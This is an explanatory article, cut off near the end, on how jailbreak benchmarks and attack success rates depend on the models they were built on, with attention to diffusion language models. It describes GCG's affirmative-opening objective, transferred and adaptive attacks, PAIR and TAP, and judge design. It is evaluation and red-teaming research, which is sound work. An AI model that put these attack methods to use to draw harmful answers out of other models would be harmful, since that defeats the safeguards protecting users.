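# Jailbreak benchmarks built on one kind of language model, and how to judge the scores of another

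## What a jailbreak benchmark measures, and two ways of generating text

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a fraudulent website. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply anyway. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often jailbreaks work. A benchmark is a fixed collection of harmful requests, usually with a set of attacks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and buyers treat the score as a sign of how safe a model is.

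Most of these benchmarks grew out of attacks on a few autoregressive chat models, which write an answer one small piece at a time from left to right. Diffusion language models, which have come into commercial use since 2025, draft many pieces of the answer in parallel and refine the draft over several steps. These models often do well on the older benchmarks, meaning that few attacks succeed, but the score alone doesn't show why.

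In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA-1.5, a diffusion model, with GCG, an automated attack that uses a model's internal workings to optimise text added to the request. GCG succeeded on 16 percent of the requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. An earlier study had found a success rate of about 50 percent for Llama-3-8B, an autoregressive model. Suppose a firm wants to use LLaDA-1.5 in a product for its customers, and someone there has to decide how much weight to give the 16 percent.

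The low rate may mean that LLaDA-1.5 is the safer model. But GCG was designed for models that write from left to right, and He and colleagues forced LLaDA-1.5 to write that way too, to keep the comparison fair. So the figure describes the model in a mode it does not normally use, and the 50 percent comes from other researchers' experiment. Even without those two complications, a low rate could mean either that harmful answers are hard to get out of the model or that GCG is the wrong tool for getting them. In *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) considered the same two explanations, robustness and incompatibility, for diffusion models in general. They decided it was incompatibility, after an attack they built for the architecture succeeded where optimised attacks designed for autoregressive models had mostly failed.

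### One request on its way through a benchmark

The most careful analysis of jailbreak tests comes from a group at Microsoft. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when two success rates can be compared. They first identify the components that produce such a rate.

A jailbreak benchmark contains a list of harmful requests. One example from the literature asks for guidance on creating a phishing website, a fake page that collects passwords. An attack changes either the wording of the request or the settings under which the model runs to try to get past the refusal. The plain-request baseline is the success rate when the tester sends the requests without an attack.

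The request then goes to the target model, whose safety is being tested. The target runs with a particular system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), sampling temperature (how much chance enters into the choice of words), maximum length and decoding scheme. The score can depend on these settings. For example, LLaDA-1.5 may score differently when forced to write from left to right than when using its own procedure, even with the same parameters.

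The answer goes to a judge, which may be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. The judge returns 1 if the answer counts as harmful and 0 if not. Flat refusals and complete working plans are easy to judge, but an answer that agrees cheerfully and then contains nothing useful is harder. *JailMeter* (2026), a proposal for stricter judging, counts an attack as successful only if the answer takes up the malicious intent and is complete. It attributes unreliable success rates to inconsistent criteria elsewhere.

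The tester repeats this for every request on the list. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack produced an answer that the judge counts as harmful. If 16 requests out of 100 end in a 1, the rate is 16 percent. The name is slightly misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, because the denominator is the number of requests, and the tester may make one attempt per request or several hundred. Raising this number, the attempt budget, can raise the rate without any change in the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, objects more broadly that a single rate is too narrow a measure of a model's security, which has many dimensions.

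### Who built the attack, and what they could reach

Before a tester can use an attack, someone has to make it with the help of a model. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreaking method as a process that takes a model L₀, a set of practice requests and a judge, and produces a set of transformations. The tester applies these transformations to the test requests and sends the results to the target model L. The attack is direct if L₀ and L are the same model, and a transfer attack if they differ. L₀ is called a source model, and the term also covers models used only to select the strongest attacks from a larger set.

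A static attack is fixed before anyone runs it on the target. Most attacks in a published benchmark are static, because the list has to stay the same for everyone who downloads it. A transferred attack is a static attack developed on a source model and applied unchanged to a different target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the attack against the particular target and its defences, and tries something else when the first idea fails.

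These labels do not capture every way a source model can affect a result. Running GCG directly on LLaDA-1.5, a diffusion model, optimises the attack strings against the model being tested, but GCG was designed for another kind of model. Re-running the algorithm on a new target therefore removes the source model's influence on the attack strings, but not its influence on the algorithm's assumptions.

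Attackers also differ in their access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters or can intervene in generation, while a black-box attacker can only send text and read the reply. He and colleagues use a strict black-box setting, in which the attacker has no access to parameters, training data, gradients, internal states or the decoding process. By that standard, an attacker who can edit a diffusion model's half-finished draft is white-box, even without seeing the parameters. An input surface is any part of the input or decoding process that an attacker can influence, and a diffusion model has input surfaces that a list of text prompts does not test.

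### The success rate as an estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues explain their main argument with a medical trial. Suppose 65 percent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40 percent on the standard one. These figures accurately describe those patients. Saying that the treatment would do the same for patients in general is an inference from a sample to a population. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, and it depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure once side effects and cost are considered. If the researchers had measured two-year survival in one group and three-year survival in the other, the comparison would be invalid however many patients they included.

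A success rate supports the same three sorts of claim, and the benchmark's users usually want the third. For that claim, Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a probabilistic threat model with three components. The success criteria define exactly what kind of answer counts as undesirable, as if an expert judged every answer against the provider's policy. The goal distribution specifies which harmful requests are of interest and how often each kind occurs. The conditions fix the attacker's constraints, resources and information, including whether the attack is direct or transferred.

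Given these, there is a true quantity to measure, which they call the attack success probability. For one attempt per request it is

α = Pr[ s(L(τ(p)), p) = 1 ],

where p is a request drawn from the goal distribution, τ is the attack's transformation, L(τ(p)) is the target's answer and s is the ideal ruling on it. Nobody observes α. The tester has a finite list of requests in place of the distribution and a fallible judge in place of s, and the attack success rate that comes out is an estimate of α.

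A comparison of rates is meaningful when it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing, meaning that the two values of α must bear on the claim as two three-year survival rates do. Measurement validity requires that each rate measure its own α accurately. A poor list of requests can make the measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier large evaluation and found that they included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied; seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about safety. The judge can also make the measurement invalid, since its errors can differ from one target to the next.

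Both conditions concern bias, which a larger sample does not reduce. On 100 requests, a rate of 16 percent has a standard error of just under 4 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between 16 and 50 percent. Readers still need to check whether the two figures estimate comparable things.

The attack success rate α depends on both the target model L and the source model L₀ used to build the attack, so it can be written as α(L, L₀). Suppose that researchers built a benchmark on model A. The benchmark estimates α(A, A) for A itself and α(B, A) for a new model B. If B's rate is lower, B may be safer, or the attacks may be less effective on B because they were built on A. These two numbers cannot separate the explanations. Source-model dependence is the part of a result that comes from the choice of source models rather than the target's safety. To support the claim that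 B is safer than A, researchers need something closer to a comparison of α(B, B) with α(A, A), using an attack-building method that works properly on each model.

α(B, A) is still useful. Many people who misuse models copy attacks that already circulate, and α(B, A) is a fair estimate of how well B would resist those attacks. It is misleading as an estimate of how well B would resist an attacker who has studied B.

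### How the two kinds of model write

Whether an attack that works on A also works on B depends partly on how each model generates text. Both kinds of model work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For brevity, the following example treats each word as one token and ignores punctuation. A user asks how to begin a white sauce, and the answer is "Melt the butter then add flour".

An autoregressive model reads the question, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the first word, and picks one: Melt. It appends Melt to the text, computes a new set of probabilities for the second word, and picks "the". Six rounds give six words. With c for the question and y₁ to y₆ for the words, the probability of the whole answer is

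P(y | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(y₆ | c, y₁, …, y₅),

or for any length, P(y | c) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). Every factor looks backwards only. The model settles on Melt before there is any butter in the sentence, and once Melt is there it stays, and all five later choices depend on it.

A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made up entirely of masks, which are placeholders for tokens still to come. In the original LLaDA, introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), the length of the answer and the number of steps are set in advance. During training, the model sees texts with a random share of their tokens masked and learns to predict the missing ones from whatever remains on either side. To write, it predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions, masks the others again, and repeats. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*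 (2026) describes the simplest version, which randomly selects the new predictions to mask again. LLaDA usually keeps the predictions with the highest confidence.

He and colleagues write one such step as a transition,

P(zₖ₋₁ | c, zₖ),

where zₖ is the partly masked answer with k steps still to go. With three steps for the white sauce, z₃ is six masks and z₀ is the finished sentence. *LLaDA-V* (2025), which extends LLaDA to images, gives the arithmetic for the random version. Let time run from 1 down to 0. In a step from time t to an earlier time s, each masked position stays masked with probability s/t and otherwise receives a word, while words already in place stay as they are. Three equal steps take t from 1 to 2/3, then to 1/3, then to 0. In the first, each of the six positions stays masked with probability 2/3, so on average two words appear. In the second the probability is 1/2 and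 there are four masks on average, so two more appear. In the last it is 0, and the remaining positions fill up.

| Round | Autoregressive model | Masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (nothing) | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| 1 | Melt | ▢ ▢ butter ▢ ▢ flour |
| 2 | Melt the | Melt ▢ butter ▢ add flour |
| 3 | Melt the butter | Melt the butter then add flour |
| 4 | Melt the butter then | (finished) |
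| 5 | Melt the butter then add | |
| 6 | Melt the butter then add flour | |

In the right-hand column, the model chooses "Melt" when "butter" and "flour" are already in place to its right. But it chooses words within the same round independently, so the third word and the last, both chosen in the first round, could both come out as "butter". The model usually generates longer answers in blocks. It finishes one block by this procedure, adds it to the context and begins the next, so even a diffusion model produces its blocks from left to right.

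Two of these differences matter for attacks such as GCG, which tries to make a model begin its response by complying. An autoregressive model cannot revise its opening and has to continue from it, so the opening matters a great deal. A masked diffusion model may fix its first word late, and it also makes provisional guesses that it then masks again. In LLaDA-1.5 under attack, He and colleagues saw fragments such as "Sure" appear in early rounds and often give way to a refusal by the end.

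The two kinds of model also differ in whether an attacker can compute the exact probability of an answer. An autoregressive model gives this probability as a product of token probabilities, and an optimising attack can try to increase it directly. A masked diffusion model can fill in the same answer in many orders, and its training objective gives only a bound on the probability, so an attack that needs the exact value has to use an approximation. In either case, the attacker learns little about what the model would write under an attack suited to it.

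### Diffusion language models in late 2026

Most language models are still autoregressive, according to Dieleman (2026) of Google DeepMind in *Continuous diffusion language models*, but the exceptions now include commercial products. On October 19, 2026, the Californian company Inception released Mercury 3, which is more than 40 times the size of its first model. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic, across a range of benchmarks and writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, four to eight times their speed. Early customers use it for customer support, tutoring, search and agents that operate a web browser. Dozens of enterprises were already using an earlier version in production, according to Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, reports that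 speed is the selling point, and it matters most when a program calls the model many times in a row.

Google has Gemini Diffusion, which outsiders cannot download, and in June 2026 it released DiffusionGemma for download. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced that the new model generates text up to four times faster. A short notice from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *蚂蚁正式发布LLaDA2.2* (2026), reports that China's Ant Group released LLaDA2.2, a diffusion model that can correct its mistakes while carrying out a task as an agent, on July 27, 2026. The safety studies have mostly used older and smaller research models: LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, Dream, and MMaDA, which also handles images.

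Not all of these models work like the white-sauce example. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens from the vocabulary instead of masks. At each step it keeps the tokens it predicts with the most confidence and replaces the rest with new random ones. A block takes about 12 steps on average. A token kept early can still change until the block is finished, whereas in the basic masked procedure a word stays once it has been kept. In *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, Mardani (2026) presents Sigma in sizes of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sigma differs even more from the masked procedure because it removes noise from the numerical vectors that represent tokens. LLaDA uses masked diffusion, so a result for it may not hold for DiffusionGemma or Sigma.

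The newer diffusion models are also derived from autoregressive ones. Sigma's training starts from the weights of autoregressive models. DiffusionGemma's developers took the finished Gemma 4, an autoregressive chat model, and retrained it with less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original. Such a model may well have inherited some of the original's refusal behavior and some of its weaknesses, so a low score need not be due to diffusion. DiffusionGemma offers an unusual way to test this, because the retrained weights can still generate text autoregressively with only a modest loss in quality. A tester can keep the weights fixed, change only the generation method, and see whether the jailbreak success rate changes.

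## Tracing the models a benchmark was built on

The notation α(L, L₀) allows only one source model, but most benchmarks have several. One model may have written the harmful requests, the attacks may have been developed against another, and a third may have labelled which answers were harmful in the data used to train the judge. To see how far a score depends on these models, a reader first has to identify them. The original papers usually name them, often in an appendix.

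Four benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 make good cases. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench together with the GCG attack. Three more benchmarks followed in early 2024: *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024).

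These benchmarks are old for the field, and newer models have replaced most of those they were built on, but researchers still use them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents HarmBench as a standardised benchmark. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) still pairs each harmful request with a fixed opening as GCG's target. The 16 percent for LLaDA-1.5 comes from a 2026 study that used JailbreakBench. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used a newer design in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, screening their requests on several systems and keeping the attacks private.

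### A procedure for the audit

A benchmark has six components where a model can leave a mark: the harmful requests, the stored attack prompts, the objective that an optimising attack pursues, the chat format and system prompt, the answer length, and the judge. For each component:

1. Write down every model involved, with its version, and what it did. It may have written text, served as the model under attack, filtered items or labelled answers.
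2. If the component comes from an older benchmark, open that paper too and repeat step 1.
3. Compare the names with the target model. The target may be on the list itself, share pretrained weights with a model on it, have learned from such a model's outputs, or have no connection.
4. Replace the component, if possible, and see whether the target's score moves. If nobody can replace it, report the score together with the models it depends on.

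The audit also covers models that wrote requests or trained the judge, because they too can bias a score, even though they are not source models in the strict sense.

### The harmful requests

For AdvBench, Zou and colleagues wrote 50 harmful requests by hand. They then prompted Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a chat model without the usual refusals, with five examples at a time to generate ten new requests, until there were 500. The dataset is repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520, so a model that reliably refuses to discuss bombs gets credit for it 24 times. Mazeika and colleagues found only 58 distinct requests in the dataset.

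Models contributed much less to HarmBench. GPT-4 condensed the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, and the researchers used it as a guide to write 510 requests themselves, 110 of which come with an image.

JailbreakBench shows why step 2 matters. Of its 100 requests, 55 are new, 27 come from HarmBench and a competition that preceded it, and 18 come from AdvBench. Those last 18 come from a dataset that Wizard-Vicuna largely generated, although JailbreakBench's developers never used that model.

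StrongREJECT has 313 requests. Its developers produced 221 of them, partly by hand and partly with GPT-4 and pplx-70b-online, a model from the search company Perplexity. The other 92 come from older collections, including 25 from AdvBench. Souly and colleagues ran the older requests through nine chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and dropped those that the models readily answered. This filter lowers the plain-request baseline of those nine models. The requests were not filtered against a new model's answers, so it may look less safe than the nine on plain requests. Selecting attacks by their success on a source model instead makes a new model look safer.

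### The stored attacks

GCG appends a string called a suffix to the harmful request. Zou and colleagues made three suffixes for their transfer experiments. They optimised two on Vicuna 7B and 13B, open chat models built on Meta's Llama, and the third on the same two models plus Guanaco 7B and 13B. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models.

Changing the source models made a large difference for Claude 1. The better of the two Vicuna suffixes succeeded on 2.6 percent of requests, and the suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded on 37.6 percent. For GPT-4, the rate fell from 34.5 to 29.1 percent. With only three suffixes, some of these differences may be due to luck in the search that produced them. Still, a buyer who saw only the 2.6 percent result would have badly underestimated Claude 1's vulnerability to suffix attacks.

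Zou and colleagues raised a related doubt about their own results. Their attacks worked best on GPT-3.5, where trying every suffix in turn raised the success rate to 86.6 percent, compared with 2.1 percent on Claude 2. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, so it was in some sense a small copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on a copy tend to work on the original. They also found that transfer improved during the first half of the optimisation and then declined, which suggests that the suffix was starting to overfit to its source models.

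HarmBench mostly avoids this problem by running its attacks afresh on each target, but two of its attack sets are transferred from other models. One is a version of GCG optimised on Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, each in two sizes. The other comes from TAP, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. For this transferred set, Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, rewrote the requests, and GPT-4 was both target and judge. Mixtral also rewrites the requests when HarmBench runs TAP directly on a new target, so it is a source model in those runs too.

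JailbreakBench publishes the attack prompts for Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The GCG prompts for the two GPT models were transferred from Vicuna. One popular hand-written template succeeded on 90 percent of requests to Vicuna and on none to the other three, and Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had blocked it. Someone who sends the Vicuna prompts to a diffusion model is testing whether they transfer to both a different model and a different architecture, and can't tell from the success rate how much each change mattered.

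StrongREJECT consists only of requests and a judge, but its paper also tests 37 existing attacks, including two versions of GCG. GCG's suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, perhaps because the newer models had been trained against them. All three models are autoregressive, so their architecture cannot explain the difference.

### Why an affirmative opening assumes left-to-right writing

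An optimising attack needs a number to improve. GCG uses the probability that the model will begin its answer by agreeing, with an opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by the request restated. With c for everything the model sees before its answer, including the suffix, and y₁* to y_H* for the tokens of the desired opening, the quantity to minimise is

ℒ(c) = −log P(y₁*, …, y_H* | c) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ* | c, y₁*, …, yᵢ₋₁*).

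This is the negative logarithm of the autoregressive product from the previous section, so lower is better. In an invented example, the opening has four tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.1, because it is more likely to refuse, and gives each of the other three 0.9, because they follow naturally once it has agreed. The whole opening then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 0.07. If a suffix only makes the model more likely to agree at the first token, raising that token's probability to 0.8, the probability of the whole opening rises to about 0.58.

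The formula does not include the harmful content that is supposed to follow. Zou and colleagues argue that once a model has begun its response by agreeing, it is likely to go on to produce that content. The argument has some force for an autoregressive model, which has to continue from its opening.

The objective fits a masked diffusion model less well, because the model may choose its first word after later words already form part of a refusal. The attacker also has to approximate P. Generating in blocks makes the objective fit somewhat better, because the model conditions later blocks on the finished first block. How badly the objective fits therefore depends on the decoding settings, so a tester should report them.

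The fixed opening has weaknesses even on autoregressive models. Zou and colleagues decided against targeting one complete harmful answer, because a model could comply in many other ways that might be more natural for it. The same objection applies, less strongly, to a single opening. They also considered targeting only the first word, but a suffix could then succeed by making the model agree to something harmless, such as telling a joke, so the opening they chose also restates the request.

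The clearest case of an autoregressive model on which the objective fails is R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained from Mistral 7B while GCG attacked it. The training penalised any probability the model gave to the affirmative opening and rewarded a fixed refusal. Afterwards, GCG succeeded on 5.5 percent of HarmBench's text requests, compared with 69.5 percent for Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training. Judged by GCG alone, R2D2 was the safest model in the study. But TAP, which seeks compliance by rewriting the request and does not aim for a fixed opening, succeeded against R2D2 on 60.8 percent of requests. PAIR, a simpler method of the same kind, succeeded on 48.0 percent.

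The plain-request baseline for R2D2 was 14.2 percent, so GCG did worse than no attack at all. The gap was larger on test requests that come with a paragraph of context, where R2D2 complied with 50.6 percent of the plain requests and 23.5 percent once GCG had added its suffix. Presumably training had made the model more likely to refuse requests containing such strings. A tester can easily check for this pattern by comparing an attack's score with the plain-request baseline. A score below the baseline reflects the attack's effect on the requests and shouldn't be counted as robustness.

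R2D2 is an extreme case because its developers trained it against exactly this objective, and Llama 2 is a more ordinary one. On JailbreakBench, GCG succeeded on 3 percent of requests to Llama 2 7B, while an attack that combines a hand-tuned template with random search succeeded on 90 percent. The two attacks also differ in their template, starting point and search method, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the objective. But the results show that a low GCG success rate is poor evidence of safety, even for the kind of model GCG was designed to attack.

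Anyone who picks up JailbreakBench's requests also picks up this objective, because the dataset stores an affirmative opening next to each one.

### Chat format, answer length and judge

These components get less attention, but they can change a score substantially. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 56 percent when Zou and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each AdvBench request, but 32.5 percent on HarmBench and 3 percent on JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute the lower JailbreakBench figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

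Differences in system prompts may also explain part of the gap between GCG's 80 percent success rate on Vicuna and its 3 percent rate on Llama 2. In JailbreakBench, Llama 2's system prompt contains instructions to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Vicuna's contains only instructions to give helpful, detailed and polite answers. A tester adding a diffusion model has to choose a system prompt for it, and either one would make the comparison with one model fairer than the comparison with the other, so the safest course is to run the test with both.

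Answer length matters because a judge can only score what the model writes. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of generated tokens could shift the success rate by up to 30 percent under the simple phrase-matching judges then in use. Earlier papers had no standard length. HarmBench fixed it at 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench uses 150 by default. The same limit can create different test conditions for different kinds of model. For an autoregressive model, a limit of 150 cuts a long answer short. The original LLaDA takes the length as a setting before it starts, so it has to fit a whole answer into 150 positions and may write a different one than it would with more room.

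The oldest judge, which came with AdvBench, searches the answer for typical refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues tested it on answers that begin by refusing but then comply. It classified 45.2 percent correctly, compared with 95.7 percent for HarmBench's own judge. Phrase matching in effect treats an opening refusal as final, much as GCG relies on an opening agreement leading to compliance.

A judge's accuracy depends partly on the answers it grades. HarmBench's judge is Llama 2 13B Chat, retrained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts on answers from a pool of 10 to 20 chat models. (For copyrighted text, HarmBench instead compares the answer with the original.) The judge agreed with human labels on 93.2 percent of HarmBench's validation set. On Chao and colleagues' own set of 300 examples, agreement fell to 78.3 percent, largely because the judge flagged harmless answers.

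Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B instead because it agreed with their human labels in 90.7 percent of cases. They gave it written instructions without training it further. Of the 200 attack examples used to choose it, 160 were built on Vicuna. StrongREJECT offers two judges: a large commercial model that follows a scoring rubric, and Gemma 2B, a small model trained on about 14,900 answers labeled by GPT-4 Turbo. More than 10,800 of those answers came from HarmBench's published results, so HarmBench's selection of models also shaped the small judge's training data.

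All of these judges are older than LLaDA, and their developers had no answers from diffusion chat models to test them on. That may not matter if such answers read like any others. But a model that picks several words at once can produce distinctive repetitions and broken sentences, and the published accuracy figures don't show how a judge will treat them. Evaluators can check this by having people label a sample of the target model's answers and comparing those labels with the judge's.

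### The four benchmarks side by side

| Component | AdvBench with GCG | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, from human examples | People, guided by GPT-4's summary of usage policies | 55 new; 27 from HarmBench and its predecessor; 18 from AdvBench | 221 by people, GPT-4 and pplx-70b-online; 92 older ones, filtered with nine chat models |
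| Attack prompts | Vicuna; for one suffix also Guanaco | Mostly built on each target; transfers from Llama 2 and Vicuna (GCG) and from GPT-4 with Mixtral (TAP) | Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with Mixtral as writer for PAIR | None of its own |
| Objective | Affirmative opening | Affirmative opening for GCG and its relatives; other methods rewrite the request | Affirmative opening stored with each request | None of its own |
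| Chat format and system prompt | Each model's default template | Instruction-tuned chat models | Set separately for Llama 2 and Vicuna | Outside the benchmark |
| Answer length | No common standard at the time | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default | Outside the benchmark |
| Judge | Refusal phrases and human judgement | Llama 2 13B, trained on GPT-4's labels | Llama 3 70B, chosen mostly on attacks built on Vicuna | A rubric for a large model, or Gemma 2B trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels |

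The same few models recur across jailbreak benchmarks. The four source models for HarmBench's transferred GCG attack all belong to the Llama 2 family. Two are Llama 2 models, and the other two are Vicuna models, which are retrained versions of Llama 2.

### Architecture or model family?

Jailbreak scores can differ widely even among models that all write from left to right, so a low score on a diffusion model may not be due to diffusion. On HarmBench, GCG succeeded on 65.5 percent of requests to Vicuna 7B and 32.5 percent of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. Both models have the same architecture and were trained from Llama 2's pretrained weights, so the 33-point difference must come from the later training and the chat set-up. That difference is nearly as large as the 34-point gap between LLaDA-1.5 and Llama-3-8B that opened this discussion.

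Mazeika and colleagues saw the same thing across their 33 models. Attack success rates were similar within a family, regardless of model size, and differed widely between families. They attribute this pattern to the training data and procedures.

Even the order in which models rank can depend on the attack. On HarmBench's test requests, the transferred GCG attack succeeds at similar rates against Llama 2 7B Chat (19.3 percent) and GPT-4 Turbo (22.3 percent). The TAP attack built on GPT-4 succeeds 7.8 percent of the time against Llama 2 and 57.7 percent of the time against GPT-4 Turbo. Each attack does relatively well against a model related to the one it was built on, but the kind of attack probably matters more here than its origin, because TAP succeeds only 9.1 percent of the time even when it attacks Llama 2 directly.

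Some of the assumptions in the table come from the architecture, so they will cause problems for a masked diffusion model regardless of who trained it. The affirmative-opening objective assumes that the model's probability factorises from left to right and that the opening constrains what follows. Phrase matching relies on the opening in a similar way. A token limit also has a different effect on a model that fixes its output length in advance.

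Other influences are specific to a family of models, such as the particular tokens in an optimised suffix, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, the usual style of refusals and shared training data. An attack that depends on these can fail on an unfamiliar autoregressive model as easily as on a diffusion model. The useful control is therefore a second autoregressive family that had no part in building the benchmark. If the attack fails there too, diffusion isn't needed to explain the diffusion model's low score. If the attack works on several unrelated autoregressive families and fails only on diffusion models, the architecture becomes a serious candidate for the cause.

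### What a tester can keep

The harmful requests are usually the easiest part to reuse because they are ordinary text. A request for a phishing page, for example, does not depend on the order in which a model writes its answer. To prepare the requests, the tester should remove near-duplicates, discard the stored openings, check each request against the product's policy, and run the plain-request baseline on the new target.

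Requests from different benchmarks are not interchangeable, though. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 83 percent of the AdvBench requests in JailbreakBench and on 58 percent of the new ones. Chao and colleagues attribute such differences to the mix of topics, and with only 18 AdvBench requests, chance also affects the result. HarmBench's requests with added context have the advantage that a model answering them gives an attacker something a search engine would not. Using Google, one of HarmBench's developers found answers to half of a sample of 20 AdvBench requests but to none of 20 requests with context.

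HarmBench's copyright requests need more care because an attack succeeds only if the model reproduces the protected text, so a model that never memorised the text gets a perfect safety score. Koala 7B, an older chat model, had an attack success rate of zero on these requests, both under every attack and when asked directly, but it complied with many of the other requests.

Testers can also use methods such as PAIR and TAP on a new architecture, because these methods only exchange text with the target. This holds as long as testers run the methods again on the new target and name the model that writes the prompts. The stored prompts are worth keeping as a test of attacks copied from elsewhere. GCG needs a new objective before its result on a masked diffusion model is good evidence of what an attacker who understands that model could do.

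## How selecting attacks on one model lowers another model's score

Researchers who store attacks in a benchmark usually keep the ones that worked, since a test made up of ineffective attacks would be useless. But each of those attacks worked on a particular model. A benchmark made up of one model's failures is harder for that model than for others, so two equally vulnerable models can get very different scores on it.

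### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a team tries a pool of candidate attacks on models A and B. Let p_A be the share of the pool that breaks A, and p_B the share that breaks B. The team also needs to know how far the two models fall to the same attacks. For two yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is the correlation coefficient φ (phi). It is 1 if the models fall to exactly the same attacks, 0 if A's failures carry no information about B's, and negative if the models tend to fall to different attacks:

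φ = [P(A and B broken) − p_A·p_B] / √(p_A(1−p_A)·p_B(1−p_B)).

The numerator is the share of attacks that break both models, minus the share that would break both if their failures were unrelated. Rearranging gives

P(A and B broken) = p_A·p_B + φ·√(p_A(1−p_A)·p_B(1−p_B)).

Now the team throws out every attack that failed on A. B's score on the finished benchmark is the share of the remaining attacks that also break B. To get it, divide the last expression by p_A:

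P(B broken | A broken) = p_B + φ·√(p_B(1−p_B)(1−p_A)/p_A).

A scores 100 percent, however few attacks it fell to in the first place.

In this invented example, a pool has 1,000 attacks, and 200 of them break each of three models, though not the same 200 each time. B is a sibling of A, with φ = 0.5. C has a new architecture, and its φ with A is 0.1. The team keeps only the 200 attacks that broke A. With every p at 0.2, the square root is 0.8, so B scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60 percent and C scores 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 28 percent. C looks far safer than A, but 144 of the discarded attacks would have broken it.

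If the team builds the benchmark on C instead, the order reverses. The last column is calculated on the assumption that φ between B and C is also 0.1.

| Model | Whole pool | Attacks that broke A | Attacks that broke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100% | 28% |
| B, sibling of A | 20% | 60% | 28% |
| C, new architecture | 20% | 28% | 100% |

Selection on A raised C's score from 20 to 28 percent. It raised the scores of A and B much more, so C's score is low only relative to theirs. But most people use benchmarks to compare models, and a new model can be more vulnerable than an old one and still look safer. If 400 of the 1,000 attacks worked on C, twice as many as on B, C would score about 50 percent on the benchmark built on A, still below B's 60.

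### Limits of the formula

The formula holds exactly for any pool, but φ depends on the pool as well as on the two models. For the same pair of models, φ may differ between role-play prompts and optimised suffixes, and it may also differ between judges.

Calculating φ also requires the results for the attacks that failed on A, which a published benchmark may leave out. A tester with only the 200 kept attacks sees that C scores 28 percent. C would get that score if 20 percent of the attacks in the pool worked on it and φ was 0.1, or if 10 percent worked and φ was 0.3. C is safer than A in the second case, but the tester can't tell from the benchmark which case is true.

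Models are also inconsistent. An attack that broke A once may fail the next time, so A will usually score below 100 percent on a retest, and the gap between A and the other models will narrow.

The formula describes choosing attacks from a fixed pool, whereas GCG writes new ones. GCG's process could be treated as a search through an enormous pool of possible strings, but nobody can measure φ over such a pool. Pairwise correlations are also not enough for a benchmark selected on several source models at once.

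### An earlier case in language understanding

Tests of language understanding had the same problem before the jailbreak benchmarks discussed here existed. By 2021, models were outscoring people on some standard tests, and researchers had begun using a strong model, called the adversary, to find harder questions. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked whether the choice of adversary biases the resulting test.

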